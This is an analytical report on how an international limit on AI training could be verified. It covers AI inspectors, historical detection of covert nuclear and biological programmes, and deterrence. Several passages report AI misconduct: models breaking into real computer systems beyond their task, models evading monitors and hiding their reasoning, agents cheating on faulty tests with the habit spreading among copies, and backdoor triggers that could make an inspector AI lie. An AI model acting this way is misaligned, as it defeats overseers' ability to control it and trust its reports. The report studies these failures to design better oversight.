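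Grossi has also had to deny that a commercial AI platform decides what the agency concludes about Iran, according to Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), an AI-written summary of a meeting. An inspectorate for AI training would face the same accusation much more often, and the accusation would be partly true if AI did most of the inspectorate's work.

Some of the workshop's general remarks are now outdated, such as the claim that AI "does not reason", but its practical advice is still more useful. It recommends small models for narrow tasks, partly because people can understand them more easily. It also recommends that the agency build its own tests for satellite image analysis under the conditions inspectors face. A model that counts ships accurately in clear commercial images might do much worse on a half-finished substation under haze.

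### Measuring an inspector by planting violations

Software security offers a better model for such tests, because organisers can plant flaws and count how many an AI finds. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, automatic systems built by seven teams searched about 54 million lines of code. Together they found 86% of the planted flaws, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

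This is directly relevant to attacking the monitoring system to find its weaknesses. It is weaker evidence that an AI could find a forbidden training technique, because security flaws are unusually easy to confirm. If an AI finds an input that crashes a program, anyone can check by running the program with that input. But people may examine a piece of code and still disagree about whether it is a new training algorithm or a harmless variation on an old one.

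*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes that AI screen all the production and research code of organisations likely to break the rules. The paper identifies two difficulties: inspectors have to confirm that the right review happens every time, and the reviewing AI has to be skilled, hard to trick and unwilling to sabotage the review. Ordinary coding tests measure only the AI's skill.

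A proper test would plant disguised violations in real codebases and have the AI examine these alongside many innocent codebases. If the AI caught all of 20 planted violations, its true miss rate could still be about 14%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the AI would have to catch about 300 in a row. The innocent codebases matter just as much, because without them the test couldn't distinguish a good inspector from an AI that flags everything.

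The same method would work for trade and financial records. Investigators could mix the records of known smuggling operations with those of thousands of honest importers and see which ones the AI picks out. A current model has probably read about famous cases such as Megaspeed and the Super Micro indictment, so it could recognise the names without having learned to recognise smuggling. The testers would therefore have to use unpublished cases or invent new ones, ideally with help from a former smuggler.

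### Models that exceed their instructions

An AI inspector needs to stay within its mandate, and some current models have failed to do so in tests. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Days later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken several unauthorised actions on the live internet during an AISI test. The testers had deliberately switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and in the first three incidents a misconfigured test environment had let the models reach the internet.

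So these were partly failures of ordinary security, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributes them to the models' "motivated reasoning" and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An AI assigned only to find hidden chips could cause a diplomatic crisis the same way. If it broke into a Chinese utility to get electricity records without authorisation, Beijing would reasonably call that an American cyberattack.

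Supervisors try to prevent this by monitoring the AI, often with another AI. One useful source of evidence has been the model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December, AISI's tests of new models had shown that many of the properties oversight relies on were weakening, some faster than its researchers had anticipated.

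AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models evaded a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

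For an inspectorate, this means an AI's explanation of its verdict is weak evidence of how it reached that verdict. The AI could clear a data centre and give five sensible reasons, none of which was the real one. Anthropic's interpretability team, for which Lindsey wrote the update, is working on methods that examine a model's internal activity directly. These methods require access to the model itself, which the country being inspected may not have.

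Good behaviour in testing may also not carry over to the job. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An AI inspector that behaved well in every rehearsal at American data centres might behave differently in a Chinese one, with unfamiliar software, documents in another language and an operator who is trying to mislead it. At least some rehearsals should therefore take place in the country being inspected.

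### When one inspector cuts a corner

Checking thousands of sites would take many copies of an AI, and copies that work together can pick up bad habits from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on this problem with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents had to write code that would pass several tests, but one test was faulty and no correct program could pass it. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. It could also cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required, which the instructions forbade.

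7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then let them see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The cheat spread among agents even when an AI reviewer caught it. The reviewer read every submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

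An AI inspector might cheat in a similar way by marking a file "clean" after reading only its summary, because the supervising software counts finished files. If other inspectors see that the software accepted this, the habit could spread through the inspectorate within hours, and every report would still look fine. Copying would also undermine the benefit of repeated checks. Three inspectors that each miss 10% of violations would all miss the same one only 0.1% of the time if they worked independently, but 10% of the time if the second and third copied the first.

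The experiments suggest several precautions:

- **Word the instructions carefully.** When agents working alone read one sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents in teams that had an empty record and didn't get that sentence, only 4 of 68 did.
- **Start each case with a fresh agent.** Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%.
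- **Let honest agents warn the others.** One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one warning from an honest agent the number was 12, and after two it was 2. But a single warning worked badly once the record had accepted the cheat, and 82% still cheated.

Much of an AI analyst's value comes from combining evidence across cases, which is harder when inspectors are kept apart. A reasonable compromise would be for inspectors to share evidence but not their verdicts or methods.

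The choice of model also matters a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But in another study Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so governments would have to test the exact model they meant to use and retest it after every update. Every task in Vaid's study was a programming problem with one faulty test, so nobody knows how far the results apply to agents that read customs forms.

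### An inspector trained by the other side

Even if an American AI passed all these tests, China would have little reason to accept it. A developer can train a model to behave normally until it encounters a secret trigger, such as a particular phrase in a file. The trigger could make the AI accuse an innocent Chinese company or overlook an American violation. The United States would have the same worry about a Chinese AI inspector.

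One answer is to use a model with *open weights*, which means anyone can download the numbers that make it up. Both governments could then test it on their own computers for as long as they liked. Testing would expose clumsy sabotage, but sabotage activated by a well-chosen trigger could escape millions of tests, and people can't yet reliably find such a trigger by examining the weights. A cheater could also practise evading detection on its own copy. And if only a very capable model can do the job, publishing it would give it to every later developer the limit is supposed to stop.

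The two governments could instead train the inspector together, each checking the other's data and code. They would need to record the training so that either could re-run parts of it. These checks would rule out many kinds of tampering, though a few poisoned documents among billions might still plant a trigger. The less advanced partner would also learn how to train such a model, which the other may consider worse than having no inspector. Joint training therefore makes most sense for small, specialised models, which the IAEA workshop preferred for other reasons.

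A third option is for each side to bring its own AI. An American AI would read Chinese records inside a sealed computer, and a Chinese AI would do the same in the United States, so neither government would have to trust a verdict from its rival's AI. The computer would have to protect the inspector's secrets as well as the host's. Harack points out that an inspector's tests may contain secrets, since a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself include that knowledge.

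Disagreements between the two governments' AIs are a problem because each government could tell its AI to raise false alarms to see more of the other's data centres, and the host's own AI will presumably find nothing wrong. An annual quota of follow-up inspections would help, since a government with only 20 a year would be foolish to waste them on accusations it knew to be false.

The last option is to have simple programs or people check the AI's findings. If the AI flags a file as containing a hidden training run, inspectors can re-run that work and compare the results. It then hardly matters who trained the AI, just as police can act on a criminal's tip if they find the stolen goods where the criminal said they would be.

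But this works only for accusations. When an AI reports that it found nothing, there is nothing to re-run, and a simple program can't show that the AI looked properly. So the options work best together, with each government relying on its own AI to reassure it that the other is complying, and supporting any accusation with evidence that the accused can check without trusting anybody's AI. Smaller countries that can't build a good inspector would have to borrow one, probably from whichever side they distrust less.

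### Does AI help the searcher or the hider?

Even a trusted and competent inspector might achieve little if AI gives more help to those hiding a data centre. The inspector may still have the advantage, because a hidden data centre needs chips, electricity and cooling, and AI cannot eliminate the heat from a 140-megawatt site. The hider also has to keep every record consistent with the cover story, since a single contradiction could expose it. AI makes it easy to compare all the records and to check them again later with better models.

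The enforcers should also have more computing power than a secret project. If 99% of the world's AI chips are at declared sites, the enforcers can run far more AI analysis than the project can, and the project would rather use its chips for training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that people may also object less to intensive monitoring of AI systems doing research than of human researchers.

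The strongest argument that AI helps the hider is that it can do much of the work of human employees, who may defect, complain or talk to their families, and it has no outside contacts to tell. By the earlier calculation, a secret operation with 1,000 staff, each with a 0.5% chance per year of reporting it, has less than a 1% chance of staying secret for a year. Replacing 950 of them with AI would raise that chance to about 78%.

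AI researchers are also very easy to copy and much harder to detect than human ones, especially if they run on consumer hardware, and they could do useful work with very few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Such innovations reduce the number of chips that someone would have to hide for a later forbidden run.

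AI can also forge evidence. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, warns of manipulated satellite images, and participants in the IAEA workshop raised concerns about fake video, audio and documents. A hider could also use AI to bury real evidence under false leads. Suppose inspectors can visit 100 sites a year and have 200 leads, one of which is real. They have a 50% chance of visiting the right site that year. If AI generates another 1,800 equally convincing false leads, the chance falls to 5%.

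Searchers can protect themselves by taking their own satellite images and getting records directly from the companies that created them. They can do little of this in a country that refuses to cooperate, where they would need it most.

A training limit also applies to the inspectors' AI. If the limit freezes the best permitted models at the level of 2028, a secret project that succeeds will have better AI than the inspectors and can use it to stay hidden. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, enforcers would need an exemption to train larger inspection models, and rivals would understandably suspect that the exemption was an excuse to keep racing.

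AI probably helps the searcher more than the hider when the forbidden project is large and the searcher has access to original records. It probably helps the hider more in research on better algorithms, and perhaps in projects of a few hundred chips, which leave so little physical evidence that detection depends mostly on documents and people. This is a guess, since nobody has tested it directly.

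The experiment would extend the contest between a hiding team and a searching team from a single data centre to a whole supply chain. The hiders would invent secret projects and plant traces of them in realistic customs, bank, electricity and satellite data. The searchers would try to find the projects with a fixed number of inspections. The organisers would run the contest with AI for neither side, for the searchers only, for the hiders only, and for both. Comparing the first version with the last would show which side gained more from AI.

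The contest's organisers should record whether anyone found each project and how long it stayed hidden. Twenty hidden projects in each version would be too few to distinguish reliably between a 60% detection rate and an 80% one, but a hundred would probably be enough. The organisers would also have to repeat the contest with every important new model, since a result from 2026 might no longer hold in 2027.

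## The historical record: how covert weapons programmes were found

Governments have hidden nuclear and biological weapons programmes from one another for decades. These cases show how long a state can conceal a large project and what usually exposes it, although there is no comparable record for data centres.

| Hidden work | Began | Outsiders found out | Lag in years | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
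| Soviet Union, Biopreparat (biological weapons) | 1973 | 1989 | 16 | A defector |
| South Africa, nuclear bombs | 1974 | 1977 | 3 | Soviet satellite images of a test site |
| Argentina, uranium enrichment | 1978 | 1983 | 5 | The government announced it |
| Iraq, uranium enrichment | 1981 | 1991 | 10 | Defeat in war, a defector, then inspectors with new powers |
| North Korea, plutonium separation | 1989 | 1992 | 3 | Inspectors' samples |
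| North Korea, uranium enrichment | about 1997 | 2002 | 5 | Intelligence on its purchases |
| Libya, uranium enrichment | 1997 | 2003 | 6 | Spies in the supplier's network and a seized cargo |
| Iran, Natanz enrichment plant | about 2000 | 2002 | 2 | Intelligence agencies and an exile group |
| Syria, nuclear reactor | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Photographs from an official's computer |
| Iran, Fordow enrichment plant | about 2006 | by 2009 | 3 at most | Intelligence agencies |
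| Iraq, alleged nuclear revival | never | 2002 | – | False alarm |

The median lag for the ten real cases is five years. It falls to three if Western agencies learned of the Argentine and Libyan programmes as early as some officials later claimed. The dates are approximate, and the lag depends heavily on what counts as the beginning. Outsiders found the plant at Natanz within about two years of the start of construction, but seventeen years after Iran began working on centrifuges in 1985.

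Routine inspections exposed only one of the ten cases, North Korea's plutonium. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines the four countries where the IAEA has investigated secret nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA started looking mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers after a war.

Inspectors were more useful once they knew where to look, partly because it is difficult to lie consistently. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. By the time inspectors noticed the contradiction, Israel had bombed Syria's reactor.

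### Iraq: the secret next door

In 1969, Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and accounted for all the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb in neighbouring buildings that the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

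The hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is getting the material. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, and a bomb typically needs uranium with about 90% of that isotope. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly began enriching uranium with calutrons, huge electromagnetic machines that the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned. Western analysts were looking for more modern methods and didn't recognise what Iraq was building.

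The programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere, and an Iraqi defector told the Americans about the calutrons. In June, inspectors photographed lorries carrying the machines away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Three months later, another team found documents about bomb design and spent four days in a Baghdad car park because the Iraqis wouldn't let it leave with the papers.

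After it invaded Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also planned to take a shortcut to a weapon by seizing its declared reactor fuel. According to Baker, it gave up because coalition bombing accidentally destroyed equipment it needed. A government could try something similar with AI chips by registering them honestly for years and then expelling the inspectors. The register would show exactly how many chips the government had, but wouldn't stop it from using them for an unauthorized training run.

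Inspectors missed the secret work because the inspection system was never meant to find secret facilities. Baker lists several explanations for that design. The negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report such facilities, thought most countries couldn't build everything they needed alone, and believed governments would never let inspectors go wherever they liked. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also relies on spies and satellites to make up for weak inspection rights. The failure in Iraq is a good reason to strengthen those rights before any country signs.

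### What inspectors gained afterwards

The IAEA first found that it already had powers it wasn't using. It could ask for the designs of new facilities earlier, and it could take *environmental samples* by wiping a surface with a cloth and testing the cloth for particles of nuclear material. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, a model for agreements that give inspectors much wider access.

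Under the protocol, a country must declare its uranium mines, centrifuge factories, related research and the other buildings on its nuclear sites, as well as its nuclear material. Inspectors can visit those places at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already inspecting the site. They can also ask to take samples almost anywhere in the country. If the government can't provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in another way.

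Baker finds no known major failure of inspections under the protocol, but they have hardly been tested, because almost no country is known to have pursued a bomb while the protocol was in force there. The exception is Iran, where inspectors sampled three suspected sites and found processed uranium at all of them. The work is slow even without a crisis. By 2021, 132 countries had both ordinary inspections and the protocol in force, and the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of them had undeclared nuclear activities.

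All the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI chips and giving it flexible powers, so that governments can strengthen it quickly when they have the political will. This is sensible, but governments took six years after the discovery in Iraq to agree on the protocol's text, and each country then had to accept it separately. That delay was tolerable because Iraq had not finished its bomb. If the first serious failure of an AI treaty results in a dangerous AI, there may be no chance to learn from it.

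### Fordow: found before it was finished

Fordow is the best example of detection by intelligence agencies. Iran built the enrichment plant in tunnels under a mountain near the city of Qom, where most bombs couldn't reach it and cameras couldn't see it. But Iran couldn't hide the digging, and Western agencies had been watching it more closely than almost any other country since the exposure of Natanz.

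On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant, reportedly only because it had learned that Western agencies already knew about it. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced the discovery. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to supply a power station but enough to make material for roughly one bomb a year. When inspectors arrived in October, they found no centrifuges installed. Enrichment there didn't begin until the end of 2011.

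So the outside world had more than two years between the announcement and the first enriched uranium. The agencies had even been able to keep their discovery secret for some time while they confirmed the plant's purpose. If they had instead found a building full of working AI chips, the owner could have finished a training run during a few months of confirmation.

### Iran without inspectors

Iran has not let the IAEA return to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Iranian nuclear facilities were hit again in a war that began in February 2026, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that October. In September 2026, Iran called the demand for normal inspections during "continuous aggression" irrational and impracticable, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid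 aggression* (2026).

The IAEA has therefore lost track of Iran's most sensitive material. Its last estimate, from 13 June 2025, was 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish the stockpile's size, condition or location.

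Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 that no inspector has seen. In November 2026 the IAEA wrote in a confidential report that it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant (described in Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). At a meeting of the agency's board six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

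During the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that Iran justified its refusal partly by citing an American reward for information about its nuclear work. This makes it harder to combine inspections with payments to whistleblowers, because a government can treat the payments as espionage and use them as an excuse to exclude the inspectors. Payments from an international body might be less provocative than payments from a rival state.

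According to the article, the gap in the agency's knowledge was 18 months. A developer could finish six consecutive 90-day training runs in that time.

### Biopreparat: sixteen years under a treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and helped to administer it, but in 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that made ordinary medicines and vaccines while secretly developing weapons from diseases such as plague and smallpox.

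Biopreparat was easy to disguise because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. Satellite images can show the building but not which of the two it is producing. In this respect, a Biopreparat plant resembles a data centre more closely than an enrichment plant does.

The best early clue was an anthrax leak in April 1979 from a military laboratory outside the network, in the city of Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found that explanation plausible. The argument continued for more than a decade. Scientists confirmed the airborne leak only after the Soviet Union collapsed and they could interview the victims' families and map where people had been on the day of the leak.

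In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France. He described a programme far larger than Western governments had imagined. They pressed the Soviet leadership in private, and in January 1991 British and American experts visited four of the institutes. Their hosts kept them away from some rooms and gave evasive answers. Kanatjan Alibekov, who had been Biopreparat's deputy director, defected to the United States in 1992 and disclosed much of the rest. President Yeltsin admitted that year that the programme had existed.

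By Alibekov's account, Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people at its peak. If it averaged only 10,000 over the sixteen years before Pasechnik left, it had one decisive defector in 160,000 person-years. The chance of a given employee exposing the programme in a given year was then about 0.0006%, roughly 800 times lower than the 0.5% assumed above for technicians at a hidden AI project. At that rate, an operation with 1,000 staff would have a better than 99% chance of getting through a year without such a defection.

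This is a single, extreme case. Soviet citizens could rarely travel, and many of Biopreparat's employees knew only their own part of the work. People in a freer country, or people who believed the project might kill their families, would probably be more willing to talk. Still, anyone who relies on whistleblowers should assume that a competent police state can keep many people quiet.

Argentina kept its enrichment project secret by telling so few people that only about a dozen in the country knew the whole of it, according to *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, a study of American, British and West German intelligence. A former Argentine official said that an American attaché asked to see the site because of satellite images, and that the Argentines camouflaged everything and gave him a false tour. The CIA later claimed to have known about the plant since 1981, but had not mentioned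 the plant in its earlier assessments.

The convention still has no inspectors. Countries spent years negotiating a system of visits and declarations, but the United States rejected the text in 2001, partly because it doubted that the visits would catch cheats and feared that they would expose commercial secrets. The same objections arise when designing inspections of data centres.

### Iraq again: a programme that wasn't there

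After missing Iraq's earlier nuclear programme, American intelligence wrongly concluded in October 2002 that Iraq was rebuilding it. Much of the case rested on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, supposedly for centrifuges but actually for ordinary rockets. Forged documents about uranium from Niger added to the suspicion.

IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002. By 7 March 2003 they had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded thirteen days later. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

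*Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* gives two reasons for the mistake. Iraq had been deliberately vague about its weapons to deter Iran. It had also deceived inspectors before, so American analysts were unwilling to believe that later inspections had worked. If a government has cheated once, its rivals may likewise ignore every clean result from an AI inspector, however accurate the test.

### How often intelligence agencies are right

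Individual cases are memorable because something went wrong, so several researchers have tried to measure the whole record. Their counts seem to contradict each other.

Political scientist Alexander Montgomery examined American assessments of 16 countries thought to have pursued nuclear weapons. He found that the United States had overestimated nine of them, according to Koch's *Weapons grade* (2010). *Misunderestimation* (2006), an earlier paper on the same question, attributes most of the errors to policy, meaning that analysts' conclusions tended to follow what their government already wanted to do. Montgomery and Adam Mount published a later version of this research in 2014.

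Alex Bollfrass compared American, British and German estimates from the Cold War and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In a 2018 article for Good Authority, he reported that British and American estimates were right well over 90% of the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. Agencies in continental Europe got half their estimates wrong.

*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) covers close to 200 judgements American analysts made from 1957 to 1966 about which countries wanted nuclear weapons. Nearly 80% of the testable judgements were correct. The analysts improved from 39% correct in 1957 to 92% in 1960, mainly because they stopped predicting that friendly countries such as Sweden and West Germany would build weapons. According to the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, only 43% of the judgements they called certain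 in 1957 and 1958 were correct, compared with 94% in the 1960s.

Montgomery gives each country one verdict, whereas the other two studies count separate estimates, so a country that analysts got wrong for three years and right for twenty could look like a failure in one study and a success in another. The verdicts can also go out of date. In 2010 Montgomery counted North Korea among the overestimates and doubted the warnings that it was enriching uranium. That November, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a new enrichment plant with about 2,000 centrifuges.

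None of the percentages is the chance of finding a secret site. Most estimates concern countries that have nothing to hide. If 95 countries out of 100 have no secret programme, an analyst who clears all 100 is right 95% of the time but misses all five that do. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* tests judgements about what governments intended, not the discovery of hidden facilities. Intentions are hard to judge. Jeffrey Richelson writes in *Spying on the Bomb*, his history of American nuclear intelligence, that not even the Indian government knew whether India would eventually build a bomb.

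Some of the patterns are more useful to an AI inspectorate than the totals:

- **Inspections help spies.** Bollfrass found that intelligence estimates were more accurate where the IAEA's rules were stricter, even though inspectors were only checking declared sites.
- **Imports can mislead.** Estimates were worse for programmes that bought a lot from abroad. British and American agencies watched the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan importing equipment and still underestimated how quickly Pakistan was progressing.
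- **Size doesn't guarantee clarity.** Analysts made more mistakes about larger and more complicated programmes, and collecting more information didn't seem to solve the problem.
- **Refusals are informative.** Analysts learned a good deal from which restrictions a government would not accept.

*Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* adds that agencies exaggerated mainly when they expected an arms race. Analysts watching for secret AI projects will almost certainly expect an AI arms race, so they should be especially careful not to overestimate their rivals. The study also found that more information about a government's intentions didn't necessarily improve the estimates. An AI that reads a million extra documents may therefore make its supervisors more confident but no more accurate.

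### The programmes nobody found

The table includes only programmes that were eventually discovered. It would omit any that stayed secret until their governments closed them, and any that are still running in secret. If five such programmes existed alongside the ten known ones, outsiders would have found only two-thirds of the total. The true typical lag would also be longer than five years, since the best-hidden programmes are the most likely to be missing.

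Baker gives some reasons to think that few nuclear programmes are missing from the historical record. A bomb deters enemies only if they know about it, so governments that succeed in building one usually want the world to know. Of the ten countries that have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce it. New leaders also tend to reveal what their predecessors did. In 1993, for example, South Africa's president disclosed that the country had built six bombs and dismantled them.

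The owner of a secret AI project might have no such reason to reveal it. They could use the AI to break into rivals' computers, trade on financial markets or design better weapons, all of which are more effective if nobody knows the AI exists. Biopreparat may again be the closer comparison, since a biological weapon is most useful when the victims can't tell who attacked them.

### Uranium and chips

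People who propose AI treaties often compare chips with fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Both are hard to make, and controlling either would control most of the danger it poses. The comparison is stronger in some respects than in others.

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce ingredient | About 25 kg of uranium-235 or 8 kg of plutonium per bomb, by the IAEA's yardstick | Hundreds to tens of thousands of chips, depending on the limit |
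| Suppliers | Many mines and a fair number of plants | A handful of advanced factories |
| Time from working plant to product | Often a year or more | Days to months |
| Traces | Radioactive particles that can remain for years | Heat and electricity use, which stop with the run |
| Final test | An explosion that sensors detect around the world | Looks like ordinary computer use |
| Finished product | Each bomb needs its own material | Free to copy |

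The concentrated supply of chips helps inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced so far can be traced to the company that owns them, and that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, not an estimate of its actual size. The limit is still very high, because a million chips as fast as the H100 could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days.

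The comparison between nuclear programmes and AI training is weakest when it comes to the traces they leave. Wiping a cloth over a wall in Iran could reveal uranium processed years earlier, so inspectors who reach a nuclear site late can often still prove what happened there. A chip used to train a forbidden model last year looks exactly like one used only to answer customers' questions, unless something recorded its work at the time, and the data centre's disks may have been wiped before inspectors arrive.

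A hidden data centre could also avoid the electricity grid by running on its own nuclear reactor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to a few hundred megawatts, enough to power 100,000 H100s. Only a few governments could build such a reactor in secret, but they include the ones that would matter most.

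Nuclear tests are much easier to detect than the preparations for them. In 1969, British intelligence promised ministers at least six months' warning of an Indian test, unless India only wanted to demonstrate a device. India exploded a device in May 1974 without any warning from British or American analysts. The international network of test sensors, by contrast, detected all six of North Korea's known tests, but completing an AI model produces no comparable signal.

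Late discovery may be less useful for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a model can be copied. When South Africa gave up its bombs, inspectors could compare the uranium it handed over with its production records. A government giving up a forbidden AI could hand over every chip and still keep the model on a disk. Finding the project after the training run could still prevent a second model, just as finding a nuclear programme after its first bomb can prevent a second bomb, but it may not eliminate the model already trained.

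### A lag of five years

The Manhattan Project took about three years to build the first atomic bombs. Every later country took longer, according to the Wilson Center's *Alexander H Montgomery*. Governments can therefore discover a nuclear programme several years late and still have time to respond. They can even survive a badly wrong estimate. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, recounts that American agencies disagreed widely about when the Soviet Union would get the bomb. They came to favour 1953 as the most likely date, but the Soviet Union got it in 1949.

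Baker applies a similarly relaxed standard to a missile that Russia developed in violation of a 1987 treaty, judging US monitoring adequate even though the United States took about five years to accuse Russia. Five years after the accusation, Russia reportedly had fewer than 100 of the missiles, too few for a large strategic advantage.

A five-year lag is as long as twenty consecutive 90-day training runs. Suppose outsiders have the same chance of discovering a secret project in every month of its life, and the median discovery takes five years, as in the table. They would then have only about a 3% chance of discovering a 90-day project before it finished, or about 6% if the median were three years.

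That is too pessimistic if the developer first has to put up a building and collect the chips. Huawei took twenty months to go from cleared land to a running data centre at Horinger. A hidden project with the same schedule plus a 90-day run would last 23 months, and outsiders would have a 23% to 36% chance of discovering it in time. To raise that chance to 90%, they would have to cut the median lag to about seven months, which is five to nine times as fast as the historical record.

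Better tools might achieve some of that. Most of the discoveries in the table came before cheap satellite images and long before AI that can read millions of records. But the tools for hiding programmes are improving too. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) simulates a race between technologies that help countries build nuclear weapons secretly and technologies that help others detect them. In its scenarios, rapid progress in AI makes it increasingly uncertain which side is ahead.

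Baker is cautiously optimistic that governments could verify an AI treaty, given enough preparation, because they have overcome similar worries about secrecy, cost and sovereignty before. But Baker's list of differences between nuclear technology and AI omits speed, which may be the most important difference. The IAEA usually inspects nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a country could turn it into a bomb. By the same rule, a declared site with 10,000 H100s would need a visit at least every three days under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because a training run there could exceed the limit in that time. Visits that frequent are hardly practical, so inspectors would have to install instruments that monitor the site continuously.

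## What follows detection: sanctions, sabotage and the threat of force

Even continuous monitoring can only detect violations of a training limit. To enforce the limit, governments must either stop forbidden runs or make threats frightening enough that nobody starts one. The evidence on how well this works comes from deterrence theory and decades of attempts to stop nuclear programmes.

### When a threat is enough

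Suppose a government would gain G from a secret project that goes undetected and lose L from one that is detected. If the chance of detection is p, the project is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. That is negative when p exceeds G/(G + L), so a government that weighs the odds this way won't cheat.

If the gain from an unauthorized training run equals the punishment for being caught, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the punishment is nine times the gain, 10% is enough. But a government that expects advanced AI to give it permanent dominance might value the gain at 99 times the punishment, and then the chance of detection has to exceed 99%.

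The historical record suggests far lower odds. If outsiders found AI projects at the rate they found nuclear and biological programmes, they would have a 23% to 36% chance of discovering a 23-month project in time. To deter a government at those odds, the punishment would have to be roughly two to three times as bad as the prize is good. When the prize is world domination, it's hard to think of a punishment that severe short of nuclear war.

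The formula also assumes that a violator who gets caught gains nothing from the project, which is true only if somebody stops the project. If enforcers punish the violator without stopping the project, the violator keeps the prize and suffers only the penalty. With a prize of 99 and a penalty of 1, the violator then has a net gain of 98 even if detection is certain.

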